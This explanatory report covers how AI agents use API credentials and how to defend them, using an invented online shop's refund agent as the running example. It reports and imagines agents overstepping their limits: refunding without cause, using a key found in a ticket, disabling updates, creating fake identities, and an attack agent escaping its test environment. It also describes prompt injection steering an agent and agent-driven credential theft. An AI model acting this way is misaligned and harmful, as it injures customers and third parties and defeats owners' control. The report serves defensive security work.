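# Securing AI agents' API access against stolen credentials and against the agents' own actions

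## How an AI agent reaches an API

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model outputs a request for an action, called a tool call. The software, called the harness, carries out the action and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. Many tool calls use an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that one program accepts from other programs. Banks, airlines and makers of office software all run APIs. An API that protects anything valuable acts only for callers with a credential, a secret or token that the API accepts as proof of who is calling.

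Once an agent has credentials, an outsider may steal and use one, or the agent itself may make a call it should not. The API can receive the same request in both cases. Where a defence sits along the path of a call largely determines whether it helps against the thief, the agent or both.

Agents are gaining more ways to reach APIs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that counted 177,436 agent tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. A rising share of these tools take actions.

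### One call from a shop's support agent

This report uses an invented example throughout, an online shop for kitchen goods whose support agent handles 200 tickets a day. The agent has three tools, which let it read tickets in the helpdesk (the web service where customers' messages arrive), look up orders in the shop's order system, and issue refunds through a payment provider. When the model finishes with a ticket, the harness posts the model's closing message as the reply to the customer. The harness runs on a server the shop rents. The model runs in an AI company's data centre, and the harness reaches it through an API as well.

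A customer writes that the kettle from order 4417 arrived cracked and asks for the $38 back. The harness sends the model the shop's standing instructions, the new ticket's number and a list of tools, with each tool's name, plain-language description and expected arguments. The model calls one tool to fetch the ticket, another to look up the order and a third to refund the customer.

A language model produces text and cannot send anything over a network by itself. Its request for the refund is therefore a short piece of structured text:

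```
{"name": "issue_refund",
 "arguments": {"order": "4417", "amount": 38.00}}
```

The harness reads this text, checks that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right form, and builds the real request to the payment provider. Only here does the credential come in:

```
POST /refunds
Authorization: Bearer <the shop's secret key>

{"order": "4417", "amount": 38.00}
```

In this arrangement the key never enters the model's text, so nobody can get the model to repeat it. Many agents lack this protection. A coding agent that can run commands and open files on its own machine may be able to read any keys stored there. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) includes secret leaks from the coding agent Devin among its eleven case studies of real attacks.

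The payment provider's API now checks that the key is genuine, still valid and permits refunds. If the key passes, the API refunds the customer and returns a confirmation. The harness adds the confirmation to the model's input and the loop runs again. The model then either makes another call or writes its closing message.

A refusal returns by the same route. The specification of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends that harnesses pass most tool errors to the model so that it can correct the arguments and retry (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). This is sensible when the error is a badly written date, but it also means that the model may respond to a refused call by trying a smaller amount or a different tool.

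The customer asked for the refund, the model selected it, the harness held the key and the payment provider received the request. Surapani and colleagues regard this separation of roles as the source of the security problem, because older access controls tie permission to a signed-in user, a particular object or a transaction. The payment provider checks the key and the request, but not the cracked kettle, the customer's wording or the model's reasoning for the refund.

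### Authentication and authorization

The API checks who is calling (authentication) and what that caller may do (authorization), two steps that people often treat as one. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) illustrates the difference with an airline. Its reservation agents may make and cancel bookings, and its boarding agents may also print the list of passengers on a flight. The airline knows who both employees are, but it withholds the list from reservation agents so that a senior manager reviews any police request for passenger names.

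A web API normally returns a 401 status code when authentication fails because the credential is missing, expired or invalid, and 403 when the credential is valid but does not authorize the action. If the shop's helpdesk token only allows reading tickets and the harness uses it to delete one, the API should return 403.

Saltzer and Schroeder describe protection as a wall around each object, with a door and a guard who compares something he knows with something the visitor has. For an API, the visitor has a string of characters, which is easy to copy. They also compare the information behind one wall to diamonds in a vault, where anyone with a copy of the combination can take any of them.

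### Keys, tokens and service accounts

The simplest credential is an API key, a long random string that a service issues to a customer and accepts until someone cancels it. A key usually identifies an account, not the person or program using it. If the shop's refund agent and its accounting script share one payment key, the provider cannot tell from the key which one sent a request.

OAuth is a standard that lets a program act in someone's account without receiving the password. The shop's support manager clicks "connect" in the harness's settings, and her browser opens a page at the helpdesk's authorization server, the component that issues tokens. She signs in and approves a list of permissions, called scopes. The server sends a one-time code back through her browser, and the harness exchanges the code for an access token and often a refresh token.

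The harness sends the access token with every request, and the token typically expires within hours or less. The refresh token lasts longer and goes only to the authorization server, which exchanges it for a new access token. Agents rely on refresh tokens more than most software does. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the Model Context Protocol, points out that traditional OAuth deployments often assume fairly short interactions between a user and an application. An agent's task may run for a long time across several systems, and the manager may have approved the connection months ago and be asleep when the agent uses it.

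A service account is an account that belongs to a program, so nobody signs in through a browser. The program proves its identity with a private key, or the cloud platform it runs on confirms its identity, and the program receives short-lived access tokens in exchange. Its calls appear under its own name, but the name alone does not show whose request started the program.

Ordinary API keys and most access tokens are bearer credentials, so they work for whoever presents them unless the issuer has tied them to a private key that only the rightful holder has. The shop's agent depends on five secrets.

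| Credential | Kind | What it permits | Where the shop keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider's key | API key | Sending text to the model at the shop's expense | Environment variable on the harness's server |
| Helpdesk access token | OAuth access token, valid for one hour | Reading all tickets and posting replies | The harness's memory |
| Helpdesk refresh token | OAuth refresh token | Obtaining new helpdesk access tokens | The harness's database, encrypted |
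| Order-system key | Private key of a service account | Obtaining short-lived tokens that can read any order | Key file on the harness's server |
| Payment key | API key | Refunding any order | Secrets manager, from which the harness fetches a copy at start-up |

An environment variable is a setting that the operating system passes to a program at startup, and a secrets manager is a separate service that stores secrets and releases them to approved programs. The shop has been more careful than many, but an intruder who takes full control of the harness's server can still reach all five credentials, because the harness must be able to use them. Encrypting the refresh token protects it if someone steals a copy of the database, but does little against an intruder who can run the program that decrypts it. Copies of credentials also turn up in places that no table lists. The security guidance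 in Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that thieves can find tokens in a server's caches and logs and in the client's storage.

### The Model Context Protocol

Every API has its own addresses, formats and error messages, so a harness once needed custom code for each. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to put one common interface in front of them. Model Context Protocol (2026), the release post for the July 2026 version, reports close to half a billion downloads a month for the main software kits. In the same post, a director at Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, says agents make nearly 20% of the company's monthly interactive queries.

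An MCP server is a program that offers tools. An MCP client, part of the harness, requests the server's list of tools, passes it to the model, and forwards the model's calls to the server. The server carries out each call, often by calling another API, and returns the result. The MCP specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and call them based on its own interpretation of the situation.

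How an MCP server gets its credentials depends on where it runs. A local server runs on the same machine as the harness and takes them from its environment. A remote server runs elsewhere, and the harness connects to it over the web with an OAuth token. The shop uses one of each. Its order look-up is a local server that receives the path to the service account's key file when it starts. The helpdesk company runs a remote server that requires the helpdesk access token. Refund requests go directly to the payment provider, without MCP.

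For remote servers that use OAuth, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the client to attach the token to every request. The server must check that the authorization server issued the token specifically for it, and must not accept or pass on any other tokens. An MCP server that calls another API on the agent's behalf therefore needs a second credential for that API, so a request may pass two checks under two different identities before it is carried out. The protocol makes OAuth authorization optional but requires servers that offer tools to have "proper access controls" of some kind.

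The July 2026 version also made each request self-contained, so the client and server no longer have to keep track of a session. The tool's name is now in a header, which lets a gateway between the harness and the server refuse a call to a forbidden tool without opening the body. The request also includes the client software's name, but the client supplies that name itself, so the server can rely only on the token.

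### Least privilege and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder's paper lists eight design principles for protecting information, two of which recur in nearly all later work on access control. Least privilege holds that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They say its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error, so it is as relevant to an agent's own mistakes as to stolen credentials. Complete mediation is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority", so checking only when a program starts or a user first signs in is not enough.

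The shop's set-up falls short of least privilege. The payment key can refund any order, including the thousands that no customer has complained about, and the order-system account can read every order, though a ticket usually concerns only one. Under the MCP specification, clients should request only the scopes they need. But when a server refuses a call because the token lacks a scope, the client requests a new token that combines the missing scope with all those it requested before. An agent working through a long and varied task can therefore end up with a broader token than any single step required.

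Access tokens make complete mediation difficult. In their 1975 paper, Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to be sceptical of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the caller's authority may have changed since. An access token is very nearly a remembered result. If the support manager withdraws the agent's access at 10:05 but its current token runs until 11:00, an API that checks only the token will keep accepting it for 55 minutes. Saltzer and Schroeder also observed that complete mediation needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. A bearer credential doesn't provide this, because anyone who has a copy can use it.

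### Calls chosen at run time

Ordinary programs have used API keys, tokens and service accounts for years. Agents use the same mechanisms but differ in how they decide which calls to make.

Suppose the shop instead used a script that refunds an order when the warehouse scans the returned parcel. A reviewer could read the code and list every request it can make. Christodorescu and colleagues draw the same contrast between agents and Android apps. An app does a fixed set of jobs, and an analyst can check the permissions its developer declares against its code. An agent has no such code to inspect, since it in effect writes a new program for each task. Their example is a browser agent that a developer asks to comment on an issue in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. For that task, the agent needs write access to one comment box. If the developer then asks it to summarise the issue,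 it needs only read access. The right permissions aren't known until the task is. The shop's agent gets 200 new tasks a day, and the harness has the payment key ready for all of them, including the many that are only questions about where a parcel is.

The model can also make different calls on different runs when given the same text. Training it never to do something makes that action rarer but doesn't rule it out. If one ticket in a hundred led to a wrong call, the shop would have two wrong calls a day.

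The agent's instructions come from the shop and the tickets come from strangers, but both reach the model in the same stream of text. A ticket may contain a sentence phrased as an order to the agent, and the model may follow it. This attack is called prompt injection. Christodorescu and colleagues note that agents often need instructions they find along the way to do their work, so telling the model to ignore all of them would not solve the problem. A tool's description is one such instruction, and an agent must follow it to use the tool. A customer who writes "please send the refund to my new card" is also giving an instruction, usually an honest one.

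## The two kinds of breach and the cases between them

Suppose the shop's support manager finds one morning that the payment provider refunded 60 orders overnight, although none of those customers had complained. Every request carried the shop's payment key. A thief may have copied the key, or the shop's own agent may have issued the refunds, either on its own or at an outsider's prompting. To distinguish these cases, we need to know whether the caller is the credential's rightful holder, meaning the person or program its owner gave it to, and whether an outsider or the agent chose the action.

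An outsider here is anyone who lacks the authority to order that particular action. A customer may ask for a refund but may not order the shop to pay one, so the customer is an outsider. An employee who uses the agent to do something outside her job is also an outsider. The answers combine in four ways.

| | An outsider chose the action | The agent chose the action |
|---|---|---|
| **The caller is not the rightful holder** | Theft: a thief uses the shop's key | Found key: the agent uses a credential that belongs to someone else |
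| **The caller is the rightful holder** | Steering: the agent follows an outsider's text and uses its own key | Excess: the agent goes beyond its task with its own key |

The simplest stolen-credential breach is theft, and the simplest agent-initiated breach is an agent doing more than it was meant to. Breaches in which someone steers the agent, or in which the agent uses keys it has found, share features of both.

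The two questions roughly match two maps that Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping separate. One shows who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and the other shows where the agent's information came from, such as the shop's instructions, a ticket or a tool's result. A decision to allow a call should draw on both. The helpdesk appears on both because the agent needs permission to read it and its tickets may contain an attacker's text.

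### Theft

The thief needs a copy of the key and a connection to the payment provider. He doesn't need to touch the model, or even know that the shop runs an agent. The API receives a valid key and a well-formed request. It may also record an unfamiliar network address or an odd burst of refunds, but the bearer key still passes the check. The theft breaks the assumption that whoever has the key is the person or program it identifies.

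That assumption was failing long before agents arrived. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four ways: misuse of valid accounts, phishing, attacks on public-facing applications, or attacks on remote services. The figure comes from the annual report of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) for the year to August 2026, as covered in ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*.

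Agents add some new ways to be careless with keys. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the NCSC and four other agencies co-wrote, warns about keys that never change and keys that several agents share. A thief who calls the API directly also bypasses any restriction that exists only in the model's instructions. If the shop limits refunds to $100 only by telling its agent not to exceed that amount, the thief can refund $900.

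### Excess

An agent can also cause a breach through its own actions, without an attacker or a stolen credential. For example, a customer asks where her kettle is, and the agent refunds it. The request passes every check because it comes from the usual server with the usual key, which permits refunds.

The assumption that a program will use only the permissions its owner had in mind fails for the agent, which can use any of its permissions on any ticket. The assumption nearly holds for the script for returned parcels, unless the script has a bug or an intruder changes its code.

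### Steering

The attacker has to put text where the agent will read it, which anyone can do by sending the shop a ticket. If the ticket claims that a new shop policy requires refunds for every order placed in March, and the agent acts on it, the API receives the same requests as in a case of excess. The attacker never has the key, but the agent has become a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it.

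Ordinary security assumes that a program treats what it reads as data, so being able to send it text doesn't give someone the authority to command it. In an example from the joint guidance, the attacker is a company's own employee. An agent that installs security patches has write access across the file system. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow it to.

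### Found keys

The shop's agent can't use a key it finds with only three tools, because the harness attaches the credential to each call. Suppose the shop adds a fourth tool that can send any web request, so that the agent can check couriers' tracking pages. A café that buys kettles in bulk writes in about a late delivery and pastes an error report from its ordering software into the ticket. The report happens to contain the café's key for the courier's API. The agent uses the key to find the parcel, then cancels the delivery so that the shop can send a replacement.

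No attacker was involved. The agent needed only a readable copy of the key and a tool that could send it. The courier's API received a valid credential from a server that had never used it before, so the courier's security staff would reasonably conclude that someone had stolen it. The café is the victim, and the cancellation didn't use the shop's own keys, so checking how those keys were used would reveal nothing.

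A script would have ignored the key in the ticket unless someone had programmed it to look for keys. The failed assumption is that programs use only the credentials their owners set up for them. The NCSC's interim advice of August 2026 allows, at least in part, for agents using other credentials. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, it recommends counting API keys, OAuth grants, SSH keys (which open remote access to computers) and logged-in sessions as part of an agent's "blast radius", the damage it could do if something went wrong. By that measure, the café's key became part of the blast radius of the shop's agent as soon as the ticket arrived.

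### Error, overreach and manipulation

The same harmful API call can have different causes. In a blog post reprinted by New Business, the NCSC discusses the joint guidance and tells organisations to consider what would happen if an agent misunderstood its task, exceeded its scope or was manipulated.

An agent makes an error when it fails to do what it was trying to do. For example, it might misread order number 4417 as 4471 and refund another customer's order. Checking the order number against the customer's account before paying would catch this, and a more capable model should make the mistake less often.

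In overreach, the agent pursues the goal it was given, but by means its owner would have forbidden. An agent told to leave no customer dissatisfied might refund everyone who sounds annoyed, because a refund settles nearly any complaint. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates to avoid restarts. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording of a goal while defeating its purpose. A more capable model may be more prone to it, since it can find more ways around an obstacle.

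Tests provide some evidence that overreach is more than hypothetical. Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed in August 2026 that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unauthorised actions while it was evaluating their hacking ability, as The Indian Express' *After incidents involving AI agents* reported. In that summer's incidents, agents created fake online identities and tried to deploy malicious code, which their developers had neither instructed nor anticipated. These evaluations gave agents cyberattack tasks, so they are a poor guide to how often a refund agent will overreach.

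Agents can pursue goals in unintended ways if their owners have not clearly defined the goals or the acceptable means, according to the NCSC's August advice, as reported in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. Clearer instructions should therefore reduce both error and overreach. They help less against manipulation, because a manipulator can adjust his wording in response to the agent's replies.

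Manipulation also makes a low failure rate more dangerous. When an agent mishandles one honest ticket in a hundred, the losses fall on customers more or less at random, but an attacker who finds wording that works one time in a hundred can keep sending it. If each attempt is independent, he has a 95% chance of at least one success after 300 tickets, and he profits from every success.

The two kinds of breach can overlap. Suppose a furious customer writes that she wants her money back for everything the shop has ever sold her, and the agent refunds her last nine orders. Her message prompted the refunds, but she was using a figure of speech and the agent misread it. Her intent may matter to the police, but the shop needs a limit on refunds whatever she meant.

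### Attackers with agents of their own

Credential thieves can also use agents. In November 2026 the NCSC published advice on automated attack frameworks such as ARTEX. The agency argued that these frameworks mostly exploit familiar weaknesses, including default and leaked credentials, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

Such an attack is theft, even though a model picks each call, because the key belongs to the shop and the attacker's agent is acting for the person who aimed it at the shop. Cancelling the key stops the agent just as it would stop a person at a keyboard. Better instructions to the shop's own model would have no effect on the attack.

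Speed still makes theft worse. A script could always send thousands of refund requests, but an agent can also speed up the earlier work of finding a leaked key, working out which service accepts it, reading the API's documentation and fixing failed calls. Tom Lovell of Infinity Group, an IT services company, told ITPro that AI changes how quickly and cheaply attackers can search for openings. Attackers may now exploit keys that once weren't worth a skilled thief's time, such as a kettle shop's payment key.

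It also shortens the time the shop has to react. If the manager reviews refunds at nine each morning, a thief who starts at six in the evening has 15 hours and can take $34,200 at one $38 refund a minute. The shop's own agent could do similar damage by misreading the refund policy, though at 200 tickets a day it would take longer. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said after the summer's incidents that relying on detection after the fact "will not be enough".

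Defenders cannot automate as much as attackers can. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, says in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* that defenders who copy attackers' use of agents risk breaking the systems they are protecting. For example, a rule that cancels the payment key whenever refunds rise sharply would stop a thief, but it would also stop the shop from paying refunds in the week after Christmas. Chismon suggests first automating the lowest-risk defensive actions, many of which advise a person without changing the system.

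### The OWASP list and the official guidance

OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its ranked lists of software risks, produced the Top 10 for Agentic Applications with help from more than 100 experts (OWASP, 2025). The top three risks are, in order, agent goal hijack, tool misuse, and identity and privilege abuse (ASI03).

ASI03 is a broad category. *OWASP Just Ranked Agent Identity Abuse as the #3 Risk*, by the pseudonymous blogger The Nexus Guard, describes it as abusing an agent's inherited authority to do things the original owner never intended. One of OWASP's examples is a privileged agent that shares its full credentials with a less privileged one. *OWASP ASI03 Explained*, by the security firm Zealynx, adds agents that share an identity across users and unaudited chains of delegation. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* includes forged identities and confused deputies.

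In terms of the two questions, the entry covers theft and some steering, and it can also cover found keys. Adversa AI's *OWASP ASI03* illustrates the entry with the theft of OAuth tokens from Drift, a chatbot product of the company Salesloft, in August 2025. The thieves used the tokens to reach more than 700 organisations in ten days. The case presumably appears in a guide to agent security because the tokens belonged to a chatbot integration. But according to Adversa AI, the attackers stole the tokens without any decision by the chatbot, so this was theft and the customers' defences against prompt injection would have been irrelevant.

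Excess fits better under tool misuse. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* defines that entry as the unsafe use of legitimate tools because of ambiguous prompts or injection, so it covers both an agent that misread a vague instruction and one that obeyed an attacker. The grouping is reasonable for people who build agents, since limiting what a tool can do helps in both cases. It is less useful to the manager with 60 unexplained refunds, who wants to know whether a new key will stop them.

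The joint guidance uses another set of categories: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. Stolen agent keys come under privilege and specification gaming under behaviour, while prompt injection appears in several places. For all these risks, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems. The shop's agent probably wouldn't meet that standard.

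### Agents as insiders

Security teams have long dealt with employees who misuse their legitimate access, and agents can pose a similar threat. Harshil Parikh of Checkmarx, a software security company, told Professional Security that deploying an agent means "onboarding a user who works nights and weekends and never asks permission". The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an attacker can exploit a compromised agent "as an insider threat", using its legitimate access to take data or disable defences while the agent appears to work normally.

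The comparison between an agent and a clerk is right about access. A firewall at the edge of the network does little against either, because both are already inside. Employers give each clerk only the access the job requires and have a second person approve large payments. Both measures can also be applied to agents.

The comparison with a dishonest employee is less helpful about motive. Employers guard against dishonest staff largely with background checks, the fear of dismissal and the threat of prosecution, none of which has an obvious equivalent for a language model. Someone who wants to corrupt an employee usually has to find her, gain her trust and offer her something she wants, and she knows she is taking a bribe. A stranger may be able to steer the shop's agent with one ticket. If many other shops use the same model, the same ticket may work on some of their agents too, whereas a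 bribe influences only the clerk who takes it.

An honest employee also follows limits that nobody wrote down. She would probably stop and ask someone before refunding the twentieth cracked kettle in an hour. With an agent, the shop has to build that pause into the surrounding software. But the shop can halt the agent at once and inspect every tool call the harness recorded, which it couldn't do with a clerk.

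### Breaches that combine several cases

Real breaches often mix these cases, which could make the division look artificial. One scenario in the joint guidance is a good test of the division. An organisation runs an agent that sorts support tickets and looks up customers' accounts. The organisation adds a third-party scheduling component with broad access, without reviewing it thoroughly. An attacker takes over the component, exploits permissions that the system checked only at start-up, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

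One breach can include both theft and steering, so each call is classified separately. If the attacker's code takes the agent's token and calls the accounts API directly, that call is theft, even if it comes from the expected machine. If the component returns text that persuades the refund agent to pay someone, the refund is steering.

The two kinds of breach need different repairs. Suppose the shop's agent can open files on the harness's server, and a stranger's ticket leads it to paste the order-system key into its reply. The stranger then uses the key from his own computer to read other customers' orders. The agent's reply is a case of steering, and the stranger's look-ups are theft. The shop has to replace the key, because the stranger can otherwise go on reading orders, and it also has to block such tickets, because the next one could extract the new key.

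A harder case arises when an outsider's text tells the agent to use someone else's key. Suppose a ticket persuaded the shop's agent to cancel the café's delivery with the café's key. By the two questions this is theft, because an outsider chose the action and the caller, the shop's agent, had no right to the key. The courier and the café should treat it as theft, since they need to revoke the key, but the shop has to treat it as steering, since its agent will obey the next such ticket too.

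The objection is strongest the morning after the refunds, when nobody yet knows what happened. The provider's record shows 60 refunds under a valid key, which could be the result of theft, steering or excess, or even of another company's agent finding the shop's key. Cancelling the key stops further refunds in all these cases. But the shop has to issue a new key before it can pay refunds again, and if its own agent made the calls, that agent can make them again with the new key.

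## Making a stolen credential hard to use

Cancelling the payment key stops a thief, but only after someone at the shop learns he has it. Until then, the damage depends on how quickly he acts and whether the copied key works on his own computer. The shop can address both before a theft.

### How credentials leak

Many credentials leak without a break-in, for example when a developer pastes a key into a program for testing and forgets to remove it before publishing the code. GitGuardian, which sells software that scans for leaked secrets, counted 28.65 million new secrets in public code on GitHub during 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Deleting a key from the code doesn't undo the leak, because the version history keeps every earlier copy of the file. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested secrets that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. These figures come from *AI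 agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, an article by GitGuardian in Help Net Security, and the company has an interest in reporting large numbers.

Developers often keep keys in the configuration files that hold a program's settings. Google's threat researchers reported in September 2026 that thieves now search the configuration files of AI development tools too (Biometric Update, *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*). Agent dashboards, the web pages where people monitor and instruct agents, also leak keys when their owners leave them open to the internet. A thief got a key from the AI research organisation METR by asking the agent behind an exposed dashboard for it.

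An agent can also leak a key in its own output. Anything it reads becomes part of the model's input and may then appear in a reply, a log or a public comment. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* describes such a gap in a version of Anthropic's coding agent that runs automatically on GitHub and reads strangers' comments. The harness could hide secrets from the commands the agent ran, but the agent's file-reading tool could still read the API key used to call the model. Anthropic has since fixed this.

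### ARTEX and the speed of theft

ARTEX is a program that automates penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. The operator types a goal, and language-model agents plan and carry out the steps. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published it on GitHub on 26 July 2026, and attackers were using it within weeks. By the time the developer withdrew it in October, other users had made more than 12,000 copies of the code, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). Cybersecurity360's *Artex* reports that Microsoft found no new attack techniques in ARTEX. Its agents use tools that testers have had for years and mostly save the attacker time.

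On 5 November Microsoft published a case in which an AI agent searching public code on GitHub found a client secret, the password an application uses to sign in to Microsoft's identity service. The agent signed in as that application and, five minutes after the search began, was copying data out of Azure Key Vault, a cloud service where companies store their secrets. According to GitGuardian's article, some of the agent's requests failed because they used the wrong version of the API, and it corrected them about 28 seconds later. The shop's agent corrects a badly written date in the same way, by retrying after an error.

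Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out that the five minutes come from a single case and are not an average. Accounts differ on the software involved. GitGuardian ties the case to an ARTEX campaign, while Cybersecurity360 writes that Microsoft attributed it only to agentic tools in general.

GitGuardian tested the searching step by giving ARTEX a simulated repository with nine planted credentials. The agent found eight in every run in which it investigated. It started looking within 13 seconds, even when the prompt didn't mention credentials. The model refused to use what it found, so the test measured only discovery.

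Thieves can be even quicker once they have a key. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes six machines that took 53 decoy credentials from bait servers over six days and tried to use them on Amazon's model service within ten seconds of each theft.

Amazon's decoys caught ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November, and the agents' requests contained records of their earlier campaigns, according to a post by Amazon's CJ Moses. In the most prominent campaign, the agents took API keys from AI applications that were open to the web, checked that the keys worked, and pooled them. They then carried out further thefts using model requests billed to the pooled keys, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. Amazon cautioned that the agents had not necessarily breached every target in the records. The campaign shows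 why thieves might want the shop's key to its model provider, even though that key can't be used to issue refunds.

Google's researchers found that one attacker had used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign to steal credentials in under six hours, and had obtained thousands of them. Separately, they found a server holding more than 23,800 secrets, including keys to cloud platforms and AI services. The average advertised price of a stolen AI account more than doubled during 2026, Biometric Update reports.

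The FBI warned in a 13 November alert about ARTEX that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, according to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*. The alert is weaker confirmation of that speed than it looks, because it summarises 11 earlier reports and describes no new incidents, according to Cybernews, and Microsoft had already published a three-hour figure for one group's attacks. Some attacks are also slower. In a case from the security company Barracuda, an attack that began with one unused cloud key took 44 hours to reach about ten cloud accounts, according to Black Engineer's *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks*.

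One ARTEX breach happened without an attacker, during a researcher's benchmark tests. The agent escaped its test environment and took customer data from an internal sales application at WorkOS, which makes tools for developers. The researcher had never chosen WorkOS as a target, but for the company it was still an intrusion. Help Net Security reports that WorkOS was slow to notice the requests.

### Estimating the exposure

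The harm from a stolen credential is at most the rate at which the thief can do harm multiplied by how long the credential still works. The credential stops working when it expires or someone revokes it.

```
harm ≤ rate of harm × min(remaining life, time to revocation)
```

The limit holds only if the rate is the fastest the thief could manage. The table uses the earlier rate of one $38 refund a minute.

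| Stolen credential | Remaining life | Time to revocation | Most he can take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90-day key that nobody misses | 90 days | Never | $4,924,800 |
| 90-day key that the manager cancels next morning | 90 days | 15 hours | $34,200 |
| 90-day key that a scanner reports quickly | 90 days | 4 minutes | $152 |
| 10-minute token | 10 minutes | 15 hours | $380 |

The shop would run out of orders to refund long before it lost $4.9 million, but the other rows are realistic. Cutting the key's life from 90 days to 30 would save nothing on the night of the theft, because the manager cancels the key after 15 hours either way. A shorter life starts to help when it is less than the time the shop takes to react.

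The shop can also limit the rate of refunds. If the payment provider accepted no more than ten an hour from this key, the overnight loss would fall from $34,200 to $5,700. NDTV Profit reports that the FBI's advice includes rate limits on business APIs. The shop's key currently has no rate limit and works from any address.

Some services automatically revoke credentials that leak in public code. Cloudflare, which runs a large network for websites, now gives its API tokens a format that scanning software can recognise. When a scanner reports a leaked token, Cloudflare deactivates it immediately and emails its creator, according to Cloudflare's *API tokens now detectable by secret scanning tools* (2026). Hutchings, Bouhmad and Varley explain in *Securing non-human identities* that if the token turns up in a private repository, GitHub only notifies the owner. Scanners also can't detect a key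 stolen from a server's memory.

If nobody revokes a stolen credential, it works until it expires. In May 2026 someone used stolen Microsoft secrets to publish malicious software packages. Microsoft reportedly never replaced the secrets, and a month later an attacker, probably the same one, used them to compromise 73 of the company's code repositories, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them*.

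A ten-minute token would have been useless a month later, and to almost anyone who found it in old code. It does much less against a fast thief. A thief copying customer records or other secrets may get everything he wants in a few minutes, and he keeps it after the token expires. The table makes the token look safe because refunds go out one at a time. If he steals a ten-minute token at a random point in its life, he has at least five minutes to use it in half of all cases, which is long enough for an attack like the one Microsoft described. *AWS Security Digest #260* reports experiments in which agents went from a leaked Amazon cloud key to copied files in about a minute. An attack that fast would finish before the token expired in nine thefts out of ten.

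A thief can also use brief access to create a credential that lasts longer. In October 2026 a group that Microsoft describes as aligned with the Chinese state used application credentials stolen from ConnectWise, an IT software company, to try to sign in to more than 2,250 of its customers' Microsoft 365 accounts. The group's more than 151,000 password guesses at eight organisations had all failed, but the application credentials didn't need a user to sign in. In one customer's account, the security firm Huntress saw an application give itself the highest administrator role. The intruders also added secrets that would expire in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. After that, the estimate has to use the new secret's lifetime and the time until someone finds it.

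A client obtains short-lived tokens with another credential, which a thief may steal instead. The secret on GitHub in Microsoft's five-minute case was a client secret, which can obtain one access token after another. The shop's helpdesk refresh token and order-system key have the same weakness.

### Tokens tied to a private key

A sender-constrained token, unlike a bearer token, works only with a private key that the token's rightful holder has. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has defined two ways to make such tokens.

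The standard RFC 9449 defines DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession). The harness creates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which it can share. When it requests an access token, it sends the public key and a proof, which is a short statement signed with the private key. The authorization server puts a hash (a short fingerprint) of the public key into the token. The harness must then send a new proof with every request.

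If the payment provider supported DPoP, a refund request would look like this:

```
POST /refunds
Authorization: DPoP <access token>
DPoP: <signed proof>
```

The signed part of the proof would contain:

```
{"htm": "POST",
 "htu": "https://api.payments.example/refunds",
 "iat": 1796119200,
 "jti": "b7Qx81",
 "ath": "<hash of the access token>"}
```

The proof's fields give the request's method, its address, the time, an identifier for the proof, and a hash of the token. The API checks the signature with the public key and checks that the key matches the key hash stored in the token. It then checks that the method, address and token hash match the request and that the proof is recent. A thief who finds only the token in a log can't sign a new proof, so the API rejects the thief's requests.

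The proof doesn't cover the body of the request, which holds the order number and the amount. A thief who found the whole request in a log could send the same token and proof with a different order until the proof became too old. An API can prevent this by storing each proof's identifier and refusing repeats. An intruder who controls the harness for a few minutes could also sign proofs dated in the future and use them later from elsewhere. The API can prevent that by requiring each proof to include a value the API recently supplied.

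Mutual TLS, which RFC 8705 applies to OAuth tokens, makes the check part of the connection. TLS is the encryption behind web addresses that begin with "https". Normally only the server shows a certificate, a signed document that links a name to a public key. With mutual TLS, the harness also shows a certificate and proves during the opening exchange that it has the matching private key. The authorization server puts a hash of the harness's certificate into the token, and the API accepts the token only over a connection that uses the same certificate. The connection protects everything sent through it, so nobody outside it can change the order or the amount.

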